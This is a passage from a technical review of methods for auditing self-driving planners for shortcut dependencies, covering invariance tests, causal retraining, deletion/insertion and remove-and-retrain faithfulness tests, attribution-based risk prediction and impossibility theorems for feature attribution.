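An invariance test needs neither labels nor a physical model. It compares an object's influence in several environments, and large differences are considered suspicious. In the synthetic test, Guo and colleagues checked whether each class of object had the same average influence in sun, in rain and at night. If a statistical test rejected equality, they flagged the influential objects of that class.

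This rule found only a fifth of the shortcuts, about the share expected if it caught the billboards in sunny conditions and missed all the mailboxes. The planner brakes for mailboxes in every environment, so their influence is stable. The rule also flagged pedestrians and vehicles cutting in, because the planner is rightly more careful about them at night or in rain. Guo and colleagues built these behaviours into their planner, which partly explains the poor score, but both problems would occur in real driving.

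CADET combines invariance with ρ, which is there to catch the stable shortcuts. Guo and colleagues tested the combination on four artificial groups of 500 queries: real hazards, shortcuts that work everywhere (global), shortcuts that work only in some environments (local), and queries with little influence. The local shortcuts had moderate values of ρ. Adding the stability term raised the share of global shortcuts that CADET found from 82% to 89%, and the share of local ones from 19% to 77%, while precision fell only from 0.99 to 0.97.

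The researchers chose each group's values of influence, ρ and σ, so these results confirm that the formula works when shortcuts have the expected profile, but not that real shortcuts have it. Outside the gate, the stability term can also penalise proper caution. Suppose a pedestrian on the kerb has Ĩ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.3. The score is 0.42, so CADET doesn't flag the pedestrian. If the planner is more careful about such pedestrians at night, raising λσ to 0.5, the score rises to 0.63 and CADET does flag the pedestrian.

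To measure σ for a particular object, the experimenter also has to show the planner the same scene in different weather or light. A simulator can do this, but recorded drives require image editing, which can also change other features of the scene.

### Retraining to remove shortcuts

A developer who can retrain the planner may try to prevent shortcuts instead of searching for them. In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) modify VAD, a planner that uses queries much as SparseDrive does. They treat the driving context as a confounder, something that affects both the network's inputs and the driver's action. In their example, other cars brake mostly at junctions in the training data, so a planner may learn to slow down at every junction, even an empty one.

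Their starting point is a formula from causal statistics called backdoor adjustment:

P(Y | do(S = s)) = Σ over z of [ P(Y | S = s, Z = z) × P(Z = z) ]

Here S is the input, Y the driver's action and Z the context. Suppose S is a braking car ahead, Y is the driver slowing down, and Z is whether this happens at a junction. Drivers slow down for a braking car in 90% of cases at junctions and in 60% elsewhere. If 80% of the braking cars in the data are at junctions, drivers in the recordings slow down in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84% of cases with a braking car. If 20% of all driving takes place at junctions, the adjusted figure is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 66%. The adjustment removes the part of the association that arises because braking cars are more common at junctions.

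The dataset doesn't list the relevant contexts, so Tang and colleagues approximate them. They run a trained VAD over the training data, collect its query vectors and group similar ones. The centres of these groups represent typical contexts, with ten for objects, three for map elements and six for the motion of road users. They then train a new planner from scratch with extra modules. Some adjust the scores the planner uses to classify objects and map elements. Others estimate how much of a query can be predicted from the typical contexts and subtract a portion of that part, with the amount set by a learned gate.

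In open-loop tests on nuScenes, the average error fell from 0.74 metres for VAD-tiny, the starting version, to 0.54 metres, and the collision rate fell from 0.44% to 0.11%. In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, which neither planner had been trained for, the driving score rose from 42.73 to 49.83. The closed-loop result matters more here because open-loop tests can hide shortcuts, although a planner can improve without relying on fewer of them.

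Tang and colleagues also tested whether the new planner depends less on the ego state. They changed the speed it received and measured the error:

| Reported speed | VAD-tiny, error (m) | CausalVAD, error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| half | 3.80 | 2.84 |
| zero | 6.94 | 4.80 |
| 100 m/s | 18.31 | 6.01 |

With the speed set to zero, the error rises by 4.26 metres for CausalVAD and 6.20 metres for VAD-tiny, the baseline. CausalVAD's rise is smaller, but both errors become about nine times as large as before, so it still depends heavily on the reported speed. The difference between the two models is clearest at 100 m/s, a speed that no car on a public road will report. The supplement to *CausalVAD* also describes VAD-tiny as having no ego-status inputs, which is hard to reconcile with its strong reaction to a false speed.

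Another test added random noise to the queries for road users. At the highest noise level, the average error rose from 0.74 to 0.98 metres for VAD-tiny and from 0.54 to 0.63 metres for CausalVAD. Tang and colleagues say this proves that their method cuts the spurious links. But a planner that responded less to all road users, relevant or not, would also be more stable. The module that Jost and colleagues added to their forecasters mostly reduced responses in this general way. Removing relevant and irrelevant road users separately would distinguish the two explanations.

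There is also reason to doubt that the training can identify shortcuts at all. Tang and colleagues leave VAD's training objective unchanged, so the new planner still learns by matching recorded drives. If a shortcut helps it match them, training favors a gate that lets the shortcut through. In the supplement, they argue that the fixed set of typical contexts prevents this by pushing the queries away from those contexts. That may happen, but the method doesn't mark which part of a context is misleading. For example, being near a pedestrian crossing is a context, but it is also a good reason to slow down. They accurately describe the method as a practical approximation of backdoor adjustment and say that it doesn't prove that the causal effect can be identified.

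Retraining produces a new planner but doesn't list the objects that the old one wrongly depended on, as CADET's audit does, so Guo and colleagues excluded it from their comparison. The two methods can still be tested against each other. Tang and colleagues also added their modules to SparseDrive, whose error fell from 0.58 to 0.53 metres. If an auditor removed the same road users from SparseDrive with and without the modules, using several replacement values, the modules should reduce the influence of implausible road users and leave that of plausible ones about the same. The auditor would have to compare raw influences in metres, not scores divided by the largest in each frame.

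## Testing whether an influence ranking is right

People read an influence ranking, including one based on attention weights or Shapley values, as a claim that the plan depends mostly on the top-ranked objects. Researchers call the ranking faithful if that claim is true of the model. Nobody has a list of the objects that a real planner's decisions depend on, so researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly.

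### Deletion and insertion

In 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two most common tests, originally for image classifiers. In a deletion test, the experimenter removes inputs in ranked order, starting from the top and without putting any back, and records how far the output has moved after each step. In an insertion test, the experimenter starts with all inputs removed and restores them in the same order. If the ranking is faithful, the output should move quickly away from its original value in the deletion test and return to it quickly in the insertion test. Averaging over all steps, or taking the area under the curve, reduces each test to one number.

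Suppose scene A also contains a tree. The toy planner never exceeds 15 m/s, and it caps the speed at 9 m/s for the slow car and 12 m/s for the mailbox. It sets no cap for the tree.

| Order | Change after each deletion (m/s) | Average | Distance from the original plan after each insertion (m/s) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car, mailbox, tree | 3, 6, 6 | 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| car, tree, mailbox | 3, 3, 6 | 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
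| tree, mailbox, car | 0, 0, 6 | 2 | 6, 3, 0 | 3 |
| all six orders | | 3.3 | | 1.3 |

A good ranking has a high average in the deletion test and a low one in the insertion test. The mailbox and the tree both score 0 under single removal, so those scores can't separate the first two orders. The deletion test rates the first order higher because it measures the mailbox's effect after the car has been removed. The insertion test rates the two orders equally because the car alone restores the plan.

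The last row is the control, which compares each ranking with random orders. Without it, a steep curve may show only that the model reacts badly to any removal. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) applies both tests, with this control, to a model that, like a planner, outputs a number instead of a class. On 30 sales series, the ranking beat random order in both tests.

The curve can also track accuracy instead of the distance between outputs. Jost and colleagues restored a vehicle's neighbours to the forecaster QEANet in order of their Shapley values, starting with the most helpful. The error fell and then rose again, more steeply on new scenes than on training scenes, which they read as a hint of overfitting. The ranking itself produces part of this U shape, because they ranked the neighbours by their effect on the error in the same scenes. Even accidental effects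 would therefore be sorted from most helpful to most harmful.

### Sufficiency and necessity

One can also test a set of inputs without ranking them. A set S is sufficient if the planner produces nearly the same plan from S alone, and necessary if the plan changes a lot without it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, score both properties for regions of camera images. For queries, their formulas become

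F_suf(S) = −‖ f(only S, e) − f(Q, e) ‖

F_nec(S) = ‖ f(Q without S, e) − f(Q, e) ‖

The first score is at most zero, and zero means that S reproduces the plan exactly. In the toy scenes, the two distances are:

| Scene | Set S | Change when only S is kept (m/s) | Change when S is removed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (without the tree) | slow car | 0 | 3 |
| A (without the tree) | mailbox | 3 | 0 |
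| B | one pedestrian | 0 | 0 |
| B | both pedestrians | 0 | 15 |
| E | parked van | 12 | 15 |
| E | van and oncoming car | 0 | 15 |

One pedestrian in scene B is sufficient for the stop but not necessary, and the van in scene E is necessary but not sufficient. Yang and colleagues add the sufficiency and necessity scores because either can mislead alone. For example, they note that a sufficient but unnecessary region may be redundant background. But the sufficient but unnecessary object in scene B is a person in the road, so a low necessity score is not a reason to dismiss an object.

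Keeping only the queries in S is the same edit as removing all the others, so the sufficiency score of S equals the necessity score of the remaining queries with the sign flipped. Both scores are measured by ablating queries, as is every step of a deletion or insertion test.

### The test shares the ranking's weaknesses

If the experimenter deletes objects by writing zeros, the test cannot distinguish the three orders. The toy planner treats a zero as a pedestrian in the road, so the first deletion stops the vehicle whichever object it replaces. Every order then gives changes of 9, 9 and 9 m/s, and the worst ranking scores as well as the best. Traces of a removed object elsewhere in the network can cause the opposite error, in which a ranking that correctly puts the lead car first scores badly.

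A ranking has an advantage when it is made with the same edit as the test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that ranking words by the effect of zeroing them should in theory do best on deletion and insertion, if the test measures changes in the predicted probability. This is certain only for the first deletion, because removing inputs one at a time doesn't show how each matters once others are gone. Even so, a high score may mostly reflect that the ranking and the test both replaced inputs with zeros.

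Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran deletion tests on more than 15 ranking methods for an image classifier, using noise, constant values, local averages and other replacements. The order of the methods changed greatly with the replacement. They also proved that this happens for linear models. For example, if the output is 2x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5, replacing an input with zero lowers the output by 2 for x₁ and by 5 for x₂, so x₂ should come first. Adding random noise that averages 0.5 shifts the output by 1 for x₁ and by 0.5 for x₂ on average, so x₁ should come first. Neither order is wrong, because each is based on the effect of a different edit.

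Insertion gave a more stable order, but Picard and colleagues suggest that this is because it favours whichever method brings the classifier back to familiar inputs fastest. Insertion starts from a picture containing only the replacement, and they found that 80% of its score came from pictures far from anything the classifier had been trained on, whereas most of the deletion score came from more familiar pictures. The same problem could arise with SparseDrive, because an insertion test would start with all 50 road-user queries neutralised.

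### Remove and retrain

Training a new network on inputs with the same gaps makes the gaps familiar to it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to build a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top 10%, 30% or more with the average colour, trained a new classifier from scratch and measured its accuracy. The better the ranking, the more accuracy should fall.

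In a control that removed 90% of the pixels at random, the original ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, while a classifier retrained on such pictures still reached 63.53%. Most of the first drop therefore came from the strangeness of the pictures, not from missing information, which is why ROAR retrains the classifier before measuring accuracy. Under ROAR, several popular ranking methods did no better than random order.

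But ROAR tests a different network. *GANMEX* (2020) describes it as more a measure of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. Hooker and colleagues accept that the model changes, and argue that a drop in accuracy still makes it very likely that the original model used the removed inputs. When accuracy doesn't drop, the inference is much weaker. Suppose a network must predict z from three inputs that share a disturbance η:

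x₁ = z + η, x₂ = η − z, x₃ = η

A network that computes x₁ − x₃ gets z exactly. If the experimenter replaces x₃ with its average, 0, the output becomes z + η instead. A network retrained without x₃ can compute (x₁ − x₂)/2 and still get z exactly, so ROAR would rate x₃ as unimportant, although the original network needs it.

Hooker and colleagues' artificial data have this structure. Four of the 16 inputs carry information about the answer, and all 16 share a disturbance. As the worst possible ranking, they put the twelve uninformative inputs first. When inputs were deleted in that order, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until all twelve were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly gave a useless ranking a good score. Yet the best linear fit to such data uses the twelve inputs to subtract the disturbance, so the finished model did depend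 on them. The test without retraining correctly showed this dependence, while ROAR, the test with retraining, correctly showed that the data held enough information without those inputs.

An audit needs the first kind of answer because it concerns the planner on the road, not a retrained one that may have learned to plan without the input.

ROAR has two further problems. The first is that a grey hole can have the shape of the thing it hides, so a retrained classifier may recognise a bird from its outline. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), the designers of a later test, ROAD, found that the shape of the mask reveals the class, and filled the gaps with estimated pixels instead of retraining. The second problem, which also affects ROAD, is that a ranking's score can rise even when the ranking has gained no information about the model. Song, Cha and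 Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed finished rankings without using the model or the data, and the ROAR scores often rose. They attribute the gains to a bias towards blurry masks.

ROAR also requires a lot of retraining, which is a drawback for planners. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of 18 ranking methods, five removal levels and three datasets, for a total of 1,350 training runs.

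### A probe that cannot fail

A test can also be circular, so that a method passes whether or not it works. Guo and colleagues found and reported such a case in their own audit, CADET. They wanted to show that masking the flagged queries makes a planner more stable, meaning less sensitive to objects that shouldn't matter. Their stability index is 1 minus the average normalised distance between the plans before and after a change to such objects. The obvious change is to delete every query with a physical plausibility ρ below 0.2.

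If a mask suppresses every query with ρ below 0.2, the probe deletes only queries that the mask has already removed. The plan can't change, so the index is exactly 1.00 for any planner. It was 1.00 on all four versions of the artificial planner.

They designed two replacements. One uses the settings that generated the scene, rather than ρ, to identify objects that are stationary and well clear of the lane, then deletes them. The other runs the complete pipeline, including the mask, with and without an added irrelevant object beside the road. The table gives the results for the standard version of the planner. The "correct responses" column gives the share of cases in which the plan changed in the right direction when a real hazard changed, such as when a lead vehicle braked.

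| Queries masked | Stability, deleting low ρ | Stability, deleting known irrelevant objects | Stability, adding an object | Correct responses | Share masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.797 | 0.795 | 0.822 | 0.69 | 0% |
| all with ρ below 0.2 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.69 | 67% |
| flagged by CADET | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.969 | 0.69 | 13% |
| high influence | 0.98 | not reported | 0.97 | 0.17 | 38% |

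The new probes remove the exact identity, but they barely lower the score of the mask that exposed the problem. A stationary object well clear of the lane will nearly always have a low ρ, so the mask deletes it in these probes too. A mask that deleted every query would score 1.00 on all three probes, because the plan would be the same whatever the experimenter added or removed. Guo and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that no masking rule can satisfy the new probes by deletion.

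Any stability score therefore has to be reported with the share of queries masked. The ρ mask beats CADET on stability by suppressing 67% of the queries, compared with CADET's 13%, and 72% of those it suppresses are objects that the planner never relied on. The share is not enough by itself. In the last row, masking influential queries gives about the same stability as CADET, but the planner then responds correctly to only 17% of changes in real hazards.

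On SparseDrive, Guo and colleagues had to go back to the ρ-based probe because real frames have no labels for irrelevant objects. They describe the result as an upper bound.

### Predicting risk from attribution maps

If nobody can check a ranking directly, its usefulness may be evidence that it is right. Yang and colleagues tested whether maps of the image regions that influenced a plan can predict when the plan will be bad. They studied three six-camera planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, on the nuScenes validation scenes.

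To make a map, they cut all six images into small patches of similar colour and merge neighbouring patches into groups. They first pick the group that most increases the sum of sufficiency and necessity, then repeatedly add the group that increases the sum most, given the groups already selected. They rank the patches within each group the same way, with all the earlier groups already selected. A patch's score is the increase in the sum when it is added. Each map took about 3 to 21 minutes, depending on the planner.

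They reduce each map to three numbers. Entropy is low when a few pixels hold most of the score. Spatial variance is low when the score within each image is concentrated around one point. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is high when one or two cameras hold most of the score. Simple regression models then use these numbers to predict how far the plan will be from the recorded path and whether it will collide with anything.

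| Measure | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with trajectory error | 0.310 | 0.299 | 0.307 |
| Same, on scenes not used for fitting | 0.298 | 0.322 | 0.343 |
| Collision prediction (AUROC) | 0.768 | 0.770 | 0.765 |
| Same, on scenes not used for fitting | 0.763 | 0.782 | 0.779 |
| Collision prediction from numbers and positions of objects | 0.611 | 0.552 | 0.635 |
| Collision prediction from maps made by RISE | 0.642 | 0.651 | 0.728 |

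AUROC is the chance that a plan with a collision gets a higher risk score than one without, so random guessing would score 0.5. The link with collisions is moderate, and it holds on new scenes. A rank correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in error ranks, but it can still help in choosing which drives to review. When the researchers flagged the riskiest tenth of samples from the new scenes, 40% to 42% of the flagged samples were also in the tenth with the largest errors, compared with 10% for a random choice.

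Speed complicates the link between the map statistics and the error. For UniAD, the ego vehicle's speed alone had a correlation of 0.399 with the error, higher than the three map statistics combined. Combining the statistics with speed and nine other scene properties raised the correlation to 0.478, so the maps did add some information.

None of this shows that the maps are faithful. The entropy, variance and Gini coefficient measure how concentrated a map is, but faithfulness depends on what the map marks. If the scores in every image were shifted slightly to the right, without any going over the edge, all three statistics would stay the same and the maps would predict risk exactly as well. But a map that had marked the lead car might now mark a billboard beside it.

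Something other than the planner's reliance on particular objects could also explain the link. At night, for instance, only a few lit patches may affect the plan, and planning may be harder for other reasons. The controls include speed, object counts and radar returns, but not light or weather.

Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with RISE, the method from Petsiuk and colleagues' paper, which scores regions by masking them at random. The predictions were weaker, which they consider consistent with RISE's poorer results on deletion and insertion. With three planners, the pattern is hard to read. RISE trailed their method most on insertion for GenAD, yet that is where its collision predictions trailed least. (The gaps on deletion fit their explanation better.)

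The comparison on deletion and insertion also favours Yang and colleagues' method, because their search tries to maximise sufficiency and necessity, summed over every step of the ranking. Summed sufficiency is essentially the score of an insertion test, and summed necessity that of a deletion test. All the methods also used the same patches and masking. A good score shows that the search worked, but not that the planner depends on the chosen regions in ordinary driving. Yang and colleagues warn against treating the statistics as a safety certificate, since the links are averages over many samples in open-loop tests.

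### Planting the answer

Another way to get a reference is to build the dependence into the planner, as Guo and colleagues did with mailboxes and billboards. They could then count CADET's misses and false alarms exactly. The probe that adds objects gives a similar check. CADET flagged 80% of the added objects, and nearly all of those it missed had an influence below the threshold.

A method that can't find a planted mailbox isn't worth trying on SparseDrive. Finding the mailbox is weaker evidence, because a planner made of hand-written rules has no attention layers in which traces of a removed object can survive, and no later layers that compensate for its loss. The test also covers only the kinds of shortcut its designers thought of, at the strengths and positions they chose.

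Planting a shortcut in a trained network would be a more convincing test. For example, the experimenter could add mailboxes to recorded scenes in which the driver was going slowly. The network might still have matched the recordings using other clues, so the experimenter would have to confirm that it learned the shortcut by adding a mailbox to an ordinary scene and checking whether the plan slows down. De Haan and colleagues came close to this experiment with the Atari networks that were shown the expert's previous action.

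Even then, the experimenter knows only one of the things the network depends on. If an audit flags the mailbox, that is a hit, but if it also flags a tree, the tree may be a false alarm or a real shortcut that nobody planted. Experimenters can therefore use a planted shortcut in a trained network to measure how often a method misses that shortcut, but not how often its other flags are wrong.

### What some scores can never reveal

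Some attribution methods can't be used to answer certain questions, however carefully the scores are computed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the model's average output over a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input.

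The question is how the output would change if one input changed a little, with the others fixed. The theorem needs two assumptions:

1. The input can vary continuously around its current value, and some of the baseline values lie outside the small range in question.
2. The kind of model is flexible enough to behave in any chosen way inside that range and to follow a piecewise linear function outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size normally are.

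Under these assumptions, take any two behaviours inside the range, such as "the output rises" and "the output stays flat". For any rule that decides between them from the attribution alone,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rate at which the rule detects the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the rate at which it identifies the first behaviour when that is present. Both are worst-case rates over the possible models. A coin toss that ignores the attribution achieves equality, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

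For example, suppose two planners each have one input, the gap to the car ahead. At the current gap of 20 metres, both output 9 m/s. Between 18 and 22 metres, the first always outputs 9 m/s, while the second goes 1 m/s faster for each extra metre. Outside that range, their outputs differ so that both average 12 m/s over the baseline gaps. By completeness, both get the same attribution, 9 − 12 = −3 m/s, although only the second would react if the car ahead moved a metre. The general proof constructs such a pair for any two behaviours and any attribution value.

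A worst case over all possible models may not apply to trained models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on real tabular and image data. They tested whether attribution methods could identify which direction of change in an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance. Gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but on images they also did no better than chance.

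The theorem doesn't cover every measure of influence. Removing one query at a time isn't a complete measure, since the resulting changes need not add up to the total change. Adding one query at a time to an empty scene isn't complete either, since the pedestrians' influences in scene B add up to 30 m/s, twice the total. The theorem also doesn't cover attention weights, plain gradients or degrees of responsibility. Whether it covers Shapley values depends on the question. The proof concerns inputs with a continuous range, and Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to inputs with more than a few distinct values. That extension doesn't include a query that is only ever present or absent, since such a query has just two values.

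A score that falls outside the theorem may still be uninformative about other changes. Removing the car shows what the planner does without it, but not what it would do if the car were a metre closer. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on the relevant inputs. Single removal does this when the question is what the planner would output without that query.

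### Checks to report

Each of these checks answers a failure described above. Most need only extra runs of the finished planner.

| What to report | The failure it would expose |
|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion curves for several replacement values, including one not used to make the ranking | With zeros, every order in the toy scene gets the same score |
| The same curves for random orders | A classifier can drop to 0.5% accuracy when the removed pixels were chosen at random |
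| Results for groups as well as single objects | One of two pedestrians looks unnecessary |
| A test score that the ranking method did not maximise | A search for sufficient and necessary regions is bound to do well on insertion and deletion |
| Results for the finished planner, separately from any retrained one | A retrained network can do without an input that the original needs |
| How the probe's objects were chosen, and whether the mask uses the same rule | The ρ mask scores exactly 1.00 |
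| The share of queries masked, and the response to real hazards afterwards | Deleting the whole scene gives perfect stability |
| Whether the marked regions contain the right objects, separately from any prediction of risk | Shifted maps predict risk equally well |
| The rate at which the method finds a shortcut planted in a trained network | Success on hand-written rules may not carry over |
| Direct runs of the exact change that the conclusion is about | Two planners can share an attribution and react differently when a car moves by a metre |
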